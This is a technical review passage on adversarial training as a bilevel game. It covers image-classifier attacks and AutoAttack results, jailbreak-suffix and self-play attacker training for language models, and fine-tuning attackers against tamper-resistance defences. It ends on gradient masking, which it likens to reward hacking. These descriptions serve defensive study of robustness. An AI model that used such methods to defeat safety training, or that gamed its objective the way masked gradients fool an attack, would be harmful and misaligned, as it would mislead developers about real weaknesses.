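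Ties between attacks matter more in a bilevel problem than in a min-max problem, where tied attacks are by definition equally bad for the defender. When the losses differ, two suffixes can make "Sure, here is how to" equally likely although one leads to real instructions and the other to a joke. The common "optimistic" formulation breaks such ties in the defender's favour, but a safety developer should assume they break in the attacker's favour.

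### The attacker's response

Suppose for now that the best attack is unique and changes smoothly with the weights. By the chain rule, the gradient of the outer loss is

$$\frac{d}{d\theta} f(\theta,\delta^*(\theta))=\nabla_\theta f+\Big(\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta f.$$

The first term is the effect of changing the weights while the attack stays fixed, and an ordinary outer step uses only this term. The second term is the effect of the attacker's response, which is how the best attack shifts when the weights change, multiplied by how much that shift affects the defender's loss.

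If the best attack lies in the interior of the attack set, the slope $\nabla_\delta a$ is zero there, and it must stay zero as the weights change. Differentiating this condition gives

$$\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}a+\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}a\,\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta}=-\big(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}a\big)^{-1}\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}a.$$

When $a=f$, the slope $\nabla_\delta f$ is also zero at the best attack, so the response term vanishes and the result reduces to Danskin's theorem. When the two functions differ, $\nabla_\delta f$ is usually nonzero at the best attack, so the response term remains.

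Dropping the response term can lead training to the wrong place. Suppose a weight $\theta$ makes a model more useful up to $\theta=1$, but attackers can exploit it. The defender's loss is $f=(\theta-1)^2/2+\delta^2$, where $\delta^2$ is the harm from an attack $\delta$. The attacker maximizes $a=\theta\delta-\delta^2/2$, so the best attack is $\delta=\theta$. Even if the developer finds the best attack before every step, freezing it during the step makes the harm independent of the weight. The outer step then follows only the slope $\theta-1$, and training ends at $\theta=1$, with a loss of 1. The response term adds $2\theta$ to the slope, because the attack grows as fast as the weight and the harm grows at a rate of $2\delta$. The full slope is $3\theta-1$, which is zero at $\theta=1/3$, where the loss is $1/3$.

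Attacks on images usually end at the edge of the attack set, where the slope needn't be zero. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* that the response term then generally remains, even if attacker and defender have exactly opposed losses. But their equations imply that, with opposed losses, the term vanishes even at the edge. A pixel value held at its limit stays there when the weights change slightly, and a pixel value inside its range has zero slope, so neither contributes to the term.

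The term does play a role in their proposed method, Fast-BAT, whose attacker maximizes a linear approximation of the loss minus a penalty for moving far from the starting point. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8, Fast-BAT reached 45.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, compared with 41.9% for fast one-step training and 41.7% for training with two-step PGD. This is weak evidence that the response term helps, because Fast-BAT also computes its attacks differently.

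Even when the two losses are exact opposites, the response term is nonzero if the search stops early. In the earlier example with $g=\theta\delta-\delta^2/2$, a search that returned $\delta=0.8\,\theta$ gave the outer step a slope of $0.8\,\theta$ instead of the correct $\theta$. The response term, which accounts for how the returned attack changes with the weight, adds $0.16\,\theta$, for a total of $0.96\,\theta$.

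*Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game* (Zuo, Liang and colleagues, 2021) computes this correction by unrolling, which means running a few attack steps on a language model's embeddings and then differentiating through all of them. The resulting English–Vietnamese translation model scored 32.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 31.6 for the best competing method. The goal was better performance on ordinary text, not resistance to attacks. As a defense, unrolling could even backfire, because training can lower the unrolled loss by changing the weights so that this particular search fails.

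### Why an attacker shouldn't maximize cross-entropy

A classifier's error on one image is either 0 or 1, so it has no useful gradient. Training therefore minimizes a smooth substitute, usually cross-entropy. Robey and colleagues argue that this substitution is sound for the defender but not for the attacker.

When a classifier gets an image wrong, its probability on the correct class is at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least $\log 2$. Cross-entropy divided by $\log 2$ is therefore at least 1 on every misclassified image, and it is never negative, so it is an upper bound on the classification error. A defender who lowers this bound far enough also lowers the error, but an attacker can raise it without causing any error. To be sure of causing an error, the attacker has to maximize the error itself or a lower bound on it.

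In the earlier ten-class example, cross-entropy was higher for a harmless image than for one that caused an error, and this gap can widen with more classes. With 1,000 classes, an image can be classified correctly with a probability of just 0.0011 on the correct class, as long as every other class has a lower one. Its cross-entropy is then 6.81. An image that causes an error, with 0.4999 on the correct class and 0.5001 on a wrong one, has a cross-entropy of only 0.69.

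Robey and colleagues also construct a case with an actual classifier. The classifier takes a two-dimensional input $(x_1, x_2)$ and has three classes, with logits (the scores that it turns into probabilities) of $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$. The input is $(0,-1)$, the first class is correct, and the attacker can move the input a distance of up to 0.8.

| Attacker maximizes | Change to the input | Logits, correct class first | Cross-entropy | Error? |
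|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (0, 0.80) | 0.20, 0, 0 | 0.97 | No |
| Margin of a wrong class | (0.57, 0.57) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | Yes |

Cross-entropy increases when the correct class loses probability, regardless of which class gains it. The attack that maximizes cross-entropy therefore brings both wrong classes slightly closer to the correct class in probability, but neither exceeds it. The better attack raises one wrong class above the correct one at the expense of the other wrong class.

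That attack maximizes the margin, the logit of a wrong class $j$ minus the logit of the correct class $y$:

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\ \max_{j\ne y}\ \big[z_j(x+\delta)-z_y(x+\delta)\big].$$

If the maximum margin is positive, the attack that reaches it causes an error, and if it is negative, no perturbation in $S$ causes one. Because the margin has a gradient and doesn't approximate the error, the attacker can search for errors directly. The defender still minimizes cross-entropy, but on the image this attacker found, so the two sides have different objectives and the game is non-zero-sum. The method runs a separate search for every wrong class, nine for CIFAR-10, and keeps the attack with the largest margin.

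Robey and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that using cross-entropy for both attacker and defender "voids all guarantees". If the true maximum of the cross-entropy over the attack set is below 0.69 for some image, then no allowed change can fool the classifier on that image. The guarantee is missing only for images where training can't get the maximum that low. On those images, the outer step may train against a harmless attack while a real error remains.

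Their method also has a theoretical gap. Its outer step holds the attack fixed, even though with more than two classes the losses are no longer exact opposites and the response term may not vanish. On CIFAR-10, the method was about as robust as standard PGD training when each used its best checkpoint, so cross-entropy may be a less harmful choice for the attacker than these examples suggest.

### The reflected loss

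Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, start from the same objection but study two classes, where they can prove how well the search does. Let $z$ be the network's output with its sign chosen so that a negative value means an error. Cross-entropy is then $\log(1+e^{-z})$. Their attacker maximizes its reflection about the origin,

$$\ell_-(z)=-\log(1+e^{z}),$$

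which is never positive and is therefore a lower bound on the error.

With two classes, the cross-entropy and the reflected loss both rise as $z$ falls, so a perfect search would find the same attack with either loss. The reflected loss only makes that attack easier to find. At $z=10$, where the network is confidently right, the slope of the cross-entropy is about 0.00005, so plain gradient steps are tiny, while the slope of the reflected loss is almost 1.

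In an experiment on handwritten zeros and ones, Mianjy and Arora attacked a small network that had received no adversarial training. They used PGD steps proportional to the gradient and limited the total length of the change to each image. The attack caused errors on 0.3% of test images when it used cross-entropy and on 25.6% when it used the reflected loss. The choice of loss made no difference for attacks that use only the sign of each gradient component.

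Training against the weak version still helped a great deal:

| Training | Errors under the cross-entropy attack | Errors under the reflected attack |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.3% | 25.6% |
| Cross-entropy attack | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| Reflected attack | 0.0% | 0.8% |

Training against an inner attack that found almost no errors in the ordinary network removed most of the errors that a stronger attack could find. One likely reason is that a network isn't yet confident early in training, so the cross-entropy still has a usable gradient. But the ordinary network would have looked almost perfectly robust if it had been tested only with the inner attack.

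Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by a constant between 0 and 1 and leave positive ones unchanged. Only the weights into the hidden layer are trained. Let $P(\delta)$ be the probability that the network puts on the wrong class under the attack $\delta$, and suppose that some attack $\delta^*$ within a distance $\nu$ of the input causes an error by a large enough margin. After $T$ sufficiently small steps of size $\eta$, PGD on the reflected loss has found an attack $\hat\delta$ with

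$$P(\delta^*)\ \le\ 2P(\hat\delta)+\frac{4\nu^2}{\eta T}.$$

With enough steps, the search reaches at least about half the wrong-class probability of the best attack. It can still miss an error, because if the best attack reaches 0.6, the theorem guarantees only about 0.3.

To prove a guarantee for a complete training run, Mianjy and Arora also assume that a flat boundary separates the two classes and that every example lies farther from it than an attack can reach. Under these assumptions, training a network of any width gives a low error rate against attacks that succeed by the required margin. The number of outer steps grows as the attack's reach approaches the distance between the examples and the boundary. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that succeed by less than the margin, except when the network is linear. As they point out, classifying data this simple doesn't require a neural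 network, but even this case had been an open problem.

With more than two classes, the attacker must decide which wrong class to promote. Mianjy and Arora choose the most likely one, and they show how this can fail. Suppose a classifier's three scores are $2x_1$, $x_1$ and $10x_2$, the input is $(1,0)$, and the attacker can move it by 0.3. The second class is the most likely wrong answer, but its score is always half that of the first, so it cannot win. The third class starts at zero, but moving $x_2$ to 0.3 raises its score to 3, above the first class's 2. Searching every wrong class, as Robey and colleagues do, avoids this failure. On CIFAR-10, reflection with the most likely wrong class as the target made no significant difference. With 16-step attacks of size 8 in training, accuracy under a 50-step attack was 48.9% without reflection and 48.8% with it.

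### Harmful answers and affirmative openings

Nobody has an equivalent of the margin for language models, because harm depends on the meaning of a whole sampled answer. GCG's substitute, the probability of an affirmative opening, is neither an upper nor a lower bound on harm, because a model can still refuse after such an opening and can give dangerous instructions without one. So the argument that the defender of an image classifier could rely on fails here too. Even if training drove the probability of the opening to zero for every suffix, harmful answers could remain.

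Suppose one suffix makes the opening 90% likely, but the model goes on to give real instructions in only 5% of those cases. Another makes the opening 30% likely, and the model then gives real instructions in 80% of those cases. If the model never gives instructions without the opening, the first suffix causes harm in 4.5% of answers and the second in 24%. GCG selects the first because it makes the opening more likely, and the outer step then trains on that suffix.

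Developers can instead have a judge model score whole answers and use reinforcement learning to train a second language model as the attacker. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) treats this as a zero-sum game and proves that a defender at a Nash equilibrium gives a safe response to any prompt. The proof assumes that a plain refusal earns a reward of zero, so the defender can always guarantee an expected reward of at least zero by refusing.

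*MAGIC* (2026) points out that this guarantee concerns only the average reward. A model whose answers earn a reward of 1 in 99% of cases and −50 in the rest averages 0.49, even though one answer in a hundred is very harmful. *MAGIC* has the attacker move first and the defender respond, and its theorem covers every answer the defender could give at equilibrium. Both results apply only if training reaches the equilibrium, and both inherit any mistakes in the reward.

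In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue against giving the attacker and defender exactly opposed rewards. If the attacker earns whatever the defender loses, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good way of declining. This is easy for the attacker and teaches the defender little about real misuse. In their game, the attacker rewrites harmful and benign requests. It is rewarded when the defender complies with a harmful request or declines a benign one, but only if the rewritten request keeps its original meaning.

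Their experiments don't show how much this choice contributes. On a fixed set of adversarial prompts, attacks succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight chatbot model, 31.6% of the time before training and 16.8% after zero-sum self-play. The version of the new game most similar to zero-sum self-play lowered the rate only to 14.9%, and it also gave attacker and defender separate weights. The rate fell to 4.7% when Paulus and colleagues changed the training algorithm and had the judge compare pairs of answers instead of scoring each one.

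### Attackers who fine-tune

When an attacker fine-tunes a model, the inner variable is the attacker's copy of the weights, $w$. The defender's weights $\theta$ enter only as the starting point. As *Bilevel gradient methods and the Morse parametric qualification condition* (2025) notes, some bilevel methods optimize the starting point of the inner run. But if the attacker's loss has a single minimum and the attacker trains until they reach it, they end up with the same weights wherever they started. The response term is then zero, and no choice of $\theta$ can help. Changing $\theta$ can protect the model only if the attacker stops early or their loss has more than one minimum.

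A quadratic loss shows how quickly the protection fades. Let the attacker minimize $(w-c)^2/2$, which has curvature 1, with a learning rate of 0.1. Each step removes 10% of the distance to $c$, so after $k$ steps

$$w_k-c=0.9^k(\theta-c),\qquad \frac{dw_k}{d\theta}=0.9^k.$$

If the defender's loss at the end of the run is $f(w_k)$, its exact gradient with respect to the original weights is $0.9^k f'(w_k)$. For a neural network, computing the equivalent of $0.9^k$ means differentiating through every fine-tuning step, which takes a lot of compute. First-order shortcuts treat this factor as 1 and apply the gradient at the fine-tuned weights directly to the original ones.

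Suppose the model is safe as long as the attacker ends at least 0.5 away from $c$.

| Fine-tuning steps | Factor $0.9^k$ | Starting distance needed for safety |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 4.1 |
| 64 | 0.0012 | 424 |

A defender who trains against five-step runs can succeed by placing the original weights 0.85 from $c$. But an attacker who takes 64 steps ends 0.001 from $c$, almost exactly where they would have ended without the defence. If the defender doubles the starting distance, the attacker needs only about seven more steps. Training against 64-step runs with the shortcut doesn't solve this, because an outer step that moves the original weights by 0.01 moves the end of the run by only about 0.00001, some 850 times less than the shortcut implies.

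In this example the shortcut gets the size of the gradient wrong but not its direction. With many weights, it gets the direction wrong too, because curvature differs across weight space. Over 64 steps, a change along a direction with curvature 1 shrinks to 0.1% of its size, while a change along one with curvature 0.01 keeps 94%. The exact gradient gives more weight to changes that last. The shortcut doesn't, so most of its update may go to changes that the attacker undoes. It still points downhill as long as all the shrinkage factors are positive. With a curvature of 15, a single step multiplies the distance by −0.5, and the shortcut moves the weights the wrong way.

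Real fine-tuning losses are not convex, so the starting point can matter much more. Where the loss curves downward, with curvature −1, the same 64 steps magnify a change in the starting weights about 450 times. Two nearby starting points on either side of a ridge can lead to different minima, only one of which restores the harmful behaviour. *Bilevel gradient methods and the Morse parametric qualification condition* calls the usual assumption of a single inner solution typically unrealistic and notes that non-convex inner problems have no complete general treatment. The quadratic example therefore doesn't prove that methods such as Tamirisa and colleagues' tamper-resistance training must fail against long fine-tuning runs.

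In a network, the developer can also change the shape of the attacker's loss near the starting point, which is impossible in the quadratic example. Suppose training leaves the model on a plateau where the curvature is 0.001 instead of 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the attacker covers less than 1% of the distance in 64 steps, so the defence looks excellent. But if the plateau is wide enough for the quadratic formula to hold, an attacker who raises the learning rate to 100 again covers 10% of the remaining distance per step. The developer would never discover this weakness if all the simulated attackers in training used the lower rate.

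## Image classifiers: what a stronger training attack buys

Researchers can measure the search gap directly in image classifiers. Most work on CIFAR-10 uses the same attack set, with pixel changes of up to 8. If two attacks on the same network give different results, the difference must come from the search or from the loss it maximizes. Researchers can compare an attack with strong reference attacks and, for small networks, with the exact worst case found by a solver.

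### How much PGD misses

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, the standard reference, to fix two weaknesses of PGD. PGD uses a fixed step size, and in the paper's tests the loss stopped rising after a few steps, at a level that a better search could exceed. It also uses cross-entropy loss, whose gradient almost vanishes when a network is confident. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 doesn't change its decisions, but it can make the computed gradient exactly zero.

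Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with steps twice as large as the permitted pixel change. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then continues from the best point so far. They also proposed a loss that ignores the scale of the logits:

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

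Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 20 and the next two have 10 and 0, the loss is −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 100 doesn't change the loss. The loss is positive only when the classifier's answer is wrong.

AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss; Auto-PGD with a version of the new loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error; and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and measured lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. For 13 models, the accuracy was more than 10 points lower. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network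 fell by only 3 points, to 44.0%.

AutoAttack can miss failures too. An exact answer requires a different approach, which Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, made fast enough for networks of useful size. They translate the network into linear constraints plus a set of on/off switches, one for each ReLU that could go either way. If a ReLU has input $v$, known to lie between $l<0$ and $u>0$, its output $r$ must satisfy

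$$r\ge v,\qquad r\ge 0,\qquad r\le u\,a,\qquad r\le v-l(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

With $a=1$ these constraints force $r=v$, and with $a=0$ they force $r=0$. The limits on pixel changes are also linear constraints. A solver then looks for an image that satisfies all the constraints and gives some wrong class a higher score than the correct one. It either returns such an image or proves that none exists.

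The number of switch settings doubles with every undecided ReLU, so the method works only on small networks. Bounds on the inputs settle most ReLUs before the solver starts. In one PGD-trained network with 400 ReLUs, an average of 55 per image remained undecided. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that deciding whether a successful attack exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no method is likely to be fast in every case.

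The table compares PGD with the exact worst case on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The first network was trained with PGD, and the others were trained to minimize a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, each for the pixel limit shown. The last column excludes images that the network misclassifies even without an attack.

| Training and pixel limit | Errors, no attack | Errors, PGD | Errors, exact | Share of added errors PGD missed |
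|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Upper bound, 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Upper bound, 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Upper bound, 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Upper bound, 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

PGD comes close to finding the worst case when the attack set is small and does worse as the set grows, as the theory of small attack sets suggests. Tjeng and colleagues also found that PGD was most likely to miss a failure when the nearest one lay close to the edge of the attack set.

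Running several attacks helps. Marro and Lombardi ran seven simple ones on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and compared the nearest failure any of them found with the true nearest failure. On CIFAR-10, the attacks overestimated the distance by 2.2% on average. If an image's nearest failure is 7.9 away, a 2.2% overestimate gives 8.07, so a test with a limit of 8 would wrongly count the image as robust. But if the nearest failure is 7 away, the attacks would still find one within the limit. These averages exclude the 12% to 16% of images on which the solver did not finish, and those images may be harder for attacks too.

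Exact verification can also show whether PGD training makes networks robust or only makes attacks fail. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used it to find the smallest changes that make small MNIST networks misclassify an image, and concluded that PGD training had made the networks more robust to all future attacks of the kind considered.

The exact worst-case accuracy of large CIFAR-10 networks is unknown, so the best check is whether different strong attacks agree. Robey and colleagues ran 30 steps of their margin attack on nine leading models and measured accuracy only 0.03 to 0.17 points above AutoAttack's. However, *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) found that on 88 CIFAR-10 images, two of AutoAttack's components often reached their best result only after the default step limit, so the standard settings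 stop them too early. Running them longer doesn't necessarily change the accuracy, because a higher loss on an image that the network already gets wrong adds no error.

### More steps in the training attack

We can use these references to judge how much a stronger inner attack improves the final network. Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10 with 5, 10 or 20 steps of their margin attack. The table gives accuracy at the best checkpoint from each run.

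| Inner attack in training | Unaltered images | Under Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Margin attack, 5 steps | 87.02% | 41.44% |
| Margin attack, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% |
| Margin attack, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% |
| Ordinary PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 44.36% |

Increasing the training attack from 5 to 20 steps raised robust accuracy by 3.8 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.9. The first doubling was the better trade-off, adding 2.9 points of robust accuracy and losing 1.7 points of ordinary accuracy. The second added about 1 point and lost 3.3. The network also became more robust by a stricter measure, as the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack rose from 48% to 52% and then to 55%. Whether the added robustness justifies the lost accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. A developer who expects nearly all inputs to be harmless would prefer the network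 trained with 5 steps.

The strongest version of the margin attack runs nine searches per image, for a total of 180 gradient steps, compared with 10 for PGD. Training with it instead of PGD improves results under Auto-PGD by only 0.9 points.

A likely reason is that 10-step PGD already found most of the errors. The network trained against it had an accuracy of 46.7% under 10-step PGD and 43.6% under the margin attack with 10 steps. So the training attack missed about 3 percentage points of error out of at least 56. Some of that difference arises because the two attacks maximize different losses.

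Training against a one-step attack can work nearly as well as training against a multi-step one. In Croce and Hein's tests, a network that Eric Wong and colleagues trained with a carefully tuned one-step attack kept 43.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than a percentage point below Mądry and colleagues' multi-step network. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in other ways. One-step training can also collapse suddenly and leave the network with no robustness.

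### Robust overfitting

A strong inner attack can also stop helping partway through training. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained networks with PGD and tested them on new images throughout the run. On CIFAR-10, the error rate under 10-step PGD fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting. On ImageNet, a much larger photo dataset, the error rate rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

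Ordinary training rarely behaves this way. Networks can memorize their training images and still keep improving on new ones, so developers usually train for as long as they can. In adversarial training, stopping early matters enough that it can account for apparent progress in methods. TRADES, a variant that balances ordinary accuracy against robustness, had seemed a substantial improvement on PGD training, with a robust error of 43.4%. But plain PGD training reached 43.2% when Rice and colleagues kept the best checkpoint, and TRADES also got worse when they let it run to the end. None of the standard remedies for overfitting they tried worked better on its own than stopping early, except that adding unlabelled images sometimes produced a better checkpoint.

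Robust overfitting is a different failure from a weak attack, which misses failures on a given image because of a search, objective or coverage gap. In robust overfitting, the attack works well, but the network has learned to resist it only on its training images. A developer can tell the two apart by running the training attack on held-out images. If it finds many more failures there than on the training images, the network has overfitted. If it finds few failures but another attack from the same attack set finds many, the training attack was too weak.

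The choice of inner attack may still affect how much a network overfits. In Robey and colleagues' experiment, the PGD-trained network's accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack fell from 45.9% at the best checkpoint to 39.5% at the last. The network trained with 10 steps of the margin attack fell only from 45.2% to 45.0%. The margin attack did not raise peak accuracy, but it removed the need for early stopping in this experiment. They take this as evidence that overfitting comes from using cross-entropy for the attacker, though one small network on one dataset is weak support for such a general claim.

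### Too few training images

With very little data, adversarial training can lower robust accuracy even if the inner attack is perfect. Jacob Clarysse, Julia Hörrmann and Fanny Yang proved this for linear classifiers in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (2022). They saw the same effect in image experiments with attacks that remove information about the class, such as masking part of the picture.

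For example, suppose one feature equals 3 for cats and −3 for dogs, and the attacker can move it by 2 toward the other class. Each image also has many irrelevant features. With few training images, some combination of these will separate the two classes by chance. Say this combination is 2 or more for every cat in the training set and −2 or less for every dog, but on new images it is noise with a standard deviation of 1.

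A classifier that separates the ordinary training images by the widest margin weights the real feature and the chance combination in the ratio 3 to 2. Under attack, the real feature is only 1 for cats, so adversarial training changes the ratio to 1 to 2. On a new cat under attack, the ordinary classifier is wrong when the noise falls below −1.5, which happens 7% of the time, while the adversarially trained one is wrong when the noise falls below −0.5, which happens 31% of the time.

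The attack weakened the real feature and left the accidental one alone, so training shifted the classifier toward the accidental feature. More training images would fix this, because a chance pattern rarely persists in a large sample, but a better search would not.

### Changes outside the attack set

A network can resist nearly every change in its attack set and still fail on changes of another type. Pratyush Maini, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter measured this in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* using three limits on changes to CIFAR-10 images, again with pixel values between 0 and 1. The per-pixel limit lets every value move by up to 0.03, about the usual 8/255. The length limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change at 0.5. The sum limit caps the total size of the changes at 12, so an attacker can change as many as 12 pixel values from 0 to 1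 if the rest of the image stays the same.

They trained the same kind of network in several ways and tested each with many attacks, including some that use no gradients. The last column counts an image only if the network withstands every attack of all three types.

| Inner attack in training | Unaltered images | Per-pixel limit | Length limit | Sum limit | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-pixel only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
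| Length only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Worst of three searches | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| All three searches | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| One joint search | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

The per-pixel network scores 50.7% on the standard test but 15.6% when the attacker can also use the other two types. This 35-point difference is a coverage gap, far larger than the few points that a better search usually finds on PGD-trained networks. The gap is partial, since per-pixel training carried over well to changes with a length limit. To explain such uneven results, Liang and colleagues suggest that a network may learn to resist only the patterns of change it has seen. Different distance limits, losses and solvers produce different patterns, some spread over the image and some concentrated in a few pixels.

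The obvious remedy is to train against all three types. One way is to run three separate PGD searches per image and train on whichever result has the highest loss. Another is to train on all three results. Maini, Wong and Kolter's method, multi steepest descent, runs a single search that can switch between types. At each step it tries one move of each type from the current point, projects each result back into the set for its type, and keeps the one with the highest loss.

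The joint search and the worst-of-three method use the same attack set and loss, so they differ only in how they search. The joint search did 12 points better against all attacks. That gain is much larger than the one Robey and colleagues got from extra steps, which suggests that search quality matters more when the attack set is varied. Part of the difference may arise because the simpler methods were hard to tune. On MNIST, the worst-of-three method reached 40% robust accuracy in only a tenth of the settings tried, whereas the joint search reached 50% in about 40% of them.

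Compared with per-pixel training, the joint search lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on per-pixel attacks and 2.2 on unaltered images, and raised it by 37 on attacks with the sum limit. This seems a good trade for anyone who doesn't know which type of attack to expect. The joint search still covers only three types, all of them small changes to pixel values. More recent networks have the same weakness to some degree. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 points for ten models from RobustBench, the public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by accuracy under AutoAttack.

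### What limits the best classifiers

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench kept 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack with the usual limit of 8. It scored 93.6% on unaltered images, 5.9 points below the best classifier without adversarial training. The record has stood since 2024 or earlier, as RobustBench lists no newer models for this setting.

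Very little of the progress since Mądry and colleagues' 44% came from stronger inner attacks. The record model is a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), with a small modification added after training. Bartoldson and colleagues used 10 steps of PGD, three more than Mądry and colleagues, and reached 73.71%. The main change was scale. Their network is very large and was trained on 500 million image samples, most of them synthetic, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. They also used the TRADES loss and other refinements.

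The last 1.6 points come from a modification introduced in *MeanSparse* (2024), which flattens small variations of the network's internal features around their average. This could also make gradient searches harder, so some of the gain might come from the evaluation missing attacks that exist, although AutoAttack's random search offers some protection against that.

More data and larger networks improved accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images, whereas adding attack steps to the small network's training traded one kind of accuracy for the other. Bartoldson and colleagues' network gets 93.7% of unaltered images right, compared with 82.1% for the small network trained with the 20-step margin attack.

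To see how far scale could go, they trained networks of many sizes on datasets of many sizes and fitted a formula for the loss. With perfect synthetic data it is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in the network, $D$ the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ stays. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Getting there would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs available in 2024. Their own largest run used more than $10^{21}$.

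The last 10 points may be mostly due to flaws in the attack set. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. If we assume that people would get all the other images right, average human accuracy is 90.5%. The team also used answers from GPT-4 and judged 727 of these images invalid, meaning that the attack had erased the object or made it look like another class. An image of a horse that now looks like a deer to most people is not a useful test of robustness. The study was small and the participants weren't independent, but human accuracy is close to where the formula levels off.

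Of the 26 points this 73.71% network is missing, larger networks and better data could in principle recover roughly 16, and no classifier should be expected to recover the other 10 or so. Bartoldson and colleagues never varied the inner attack, so any gain from a better training attack is absorbed into the fitted constants, including $E$. The closest evidence comes from the small network, which gained about one point when the attack went from 10 to 20 steps. If large networks gain a similar amount, a stronger search over the same attack set would recover perhaps a point or two of the 26 and would need at least twice as much compute for the attack.

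## Gradient masking: when training disables the attack and leaves the weakness

For PGD-trained image classifiers, the search gap is usually a few percentage points. But training changes the network that the inner attack searches, and sometimes the attack stops finding failures that still exist. This is called gradient masking, and it widens the search gap.

Suppose an attacker can change a pixel value by up to 8 in either direction, and the loss rises steadily from 0.1 at −8 to 0.9 at +8. A one-step attack computes the slope at the original value and, because the loss rises to the right, moves to +8. Good training would lower the loss there to 0.1. But a small dip just to the right of the original value would reverse the slope at that point and send the attack to −8, where the loss is already 0.1. The developer sees a loss of 0.1 either way, although with the dip the worst case is still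 0.9. PGD with random starts is less likely to fail this way, because most of its starting points lie outside the dip and still lead up to +8.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, point out that training a flexible network against a one-step attack has at least two very different optimal solutions. In one, no permitted change causes a high loss. In the other, such changes exist but the attack has become bad at finding them. They compare the second solution to reward hacking, where a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer didn't intend.

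The outer step treats the altered image as fixed, so it doesn't optimize the weights to mislead the attack. But if a weight change happens to do so, the reported loss falls, and later steps aren't pushed to undo the change because the failure no longer turns up in training.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) reported an early large-scale case in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They trained an ImageNet classifier against a one-step attack that pushes each image toward the class the network considers least likely. When the attack could change each pixel value by up to 16 on the 255-point scale, the network classified 73.9% of images correctly, almost as many as without the attack. Under a multi-step version, it classified 1.5% correctly, compared with 0.7% for a network without adversarial training.

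Tramèr and colleagues later examined that classifier. The one-step attack reached 19% of the loss of a multi-step attack on an ordinary network of the same design, but only 7% on the trained network. The trained network's gradients were larger on average, so training had not simply flattened the loss. Images altered to fool a different network caused errors in the trained network 36.3% of the time, compared with 26.6% for images altered using its own gradients. An attacker with full access to the weights should do at least as well as one without it, so the trained network's gradients were misleading.

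### Shattered, random and vanishing gradients

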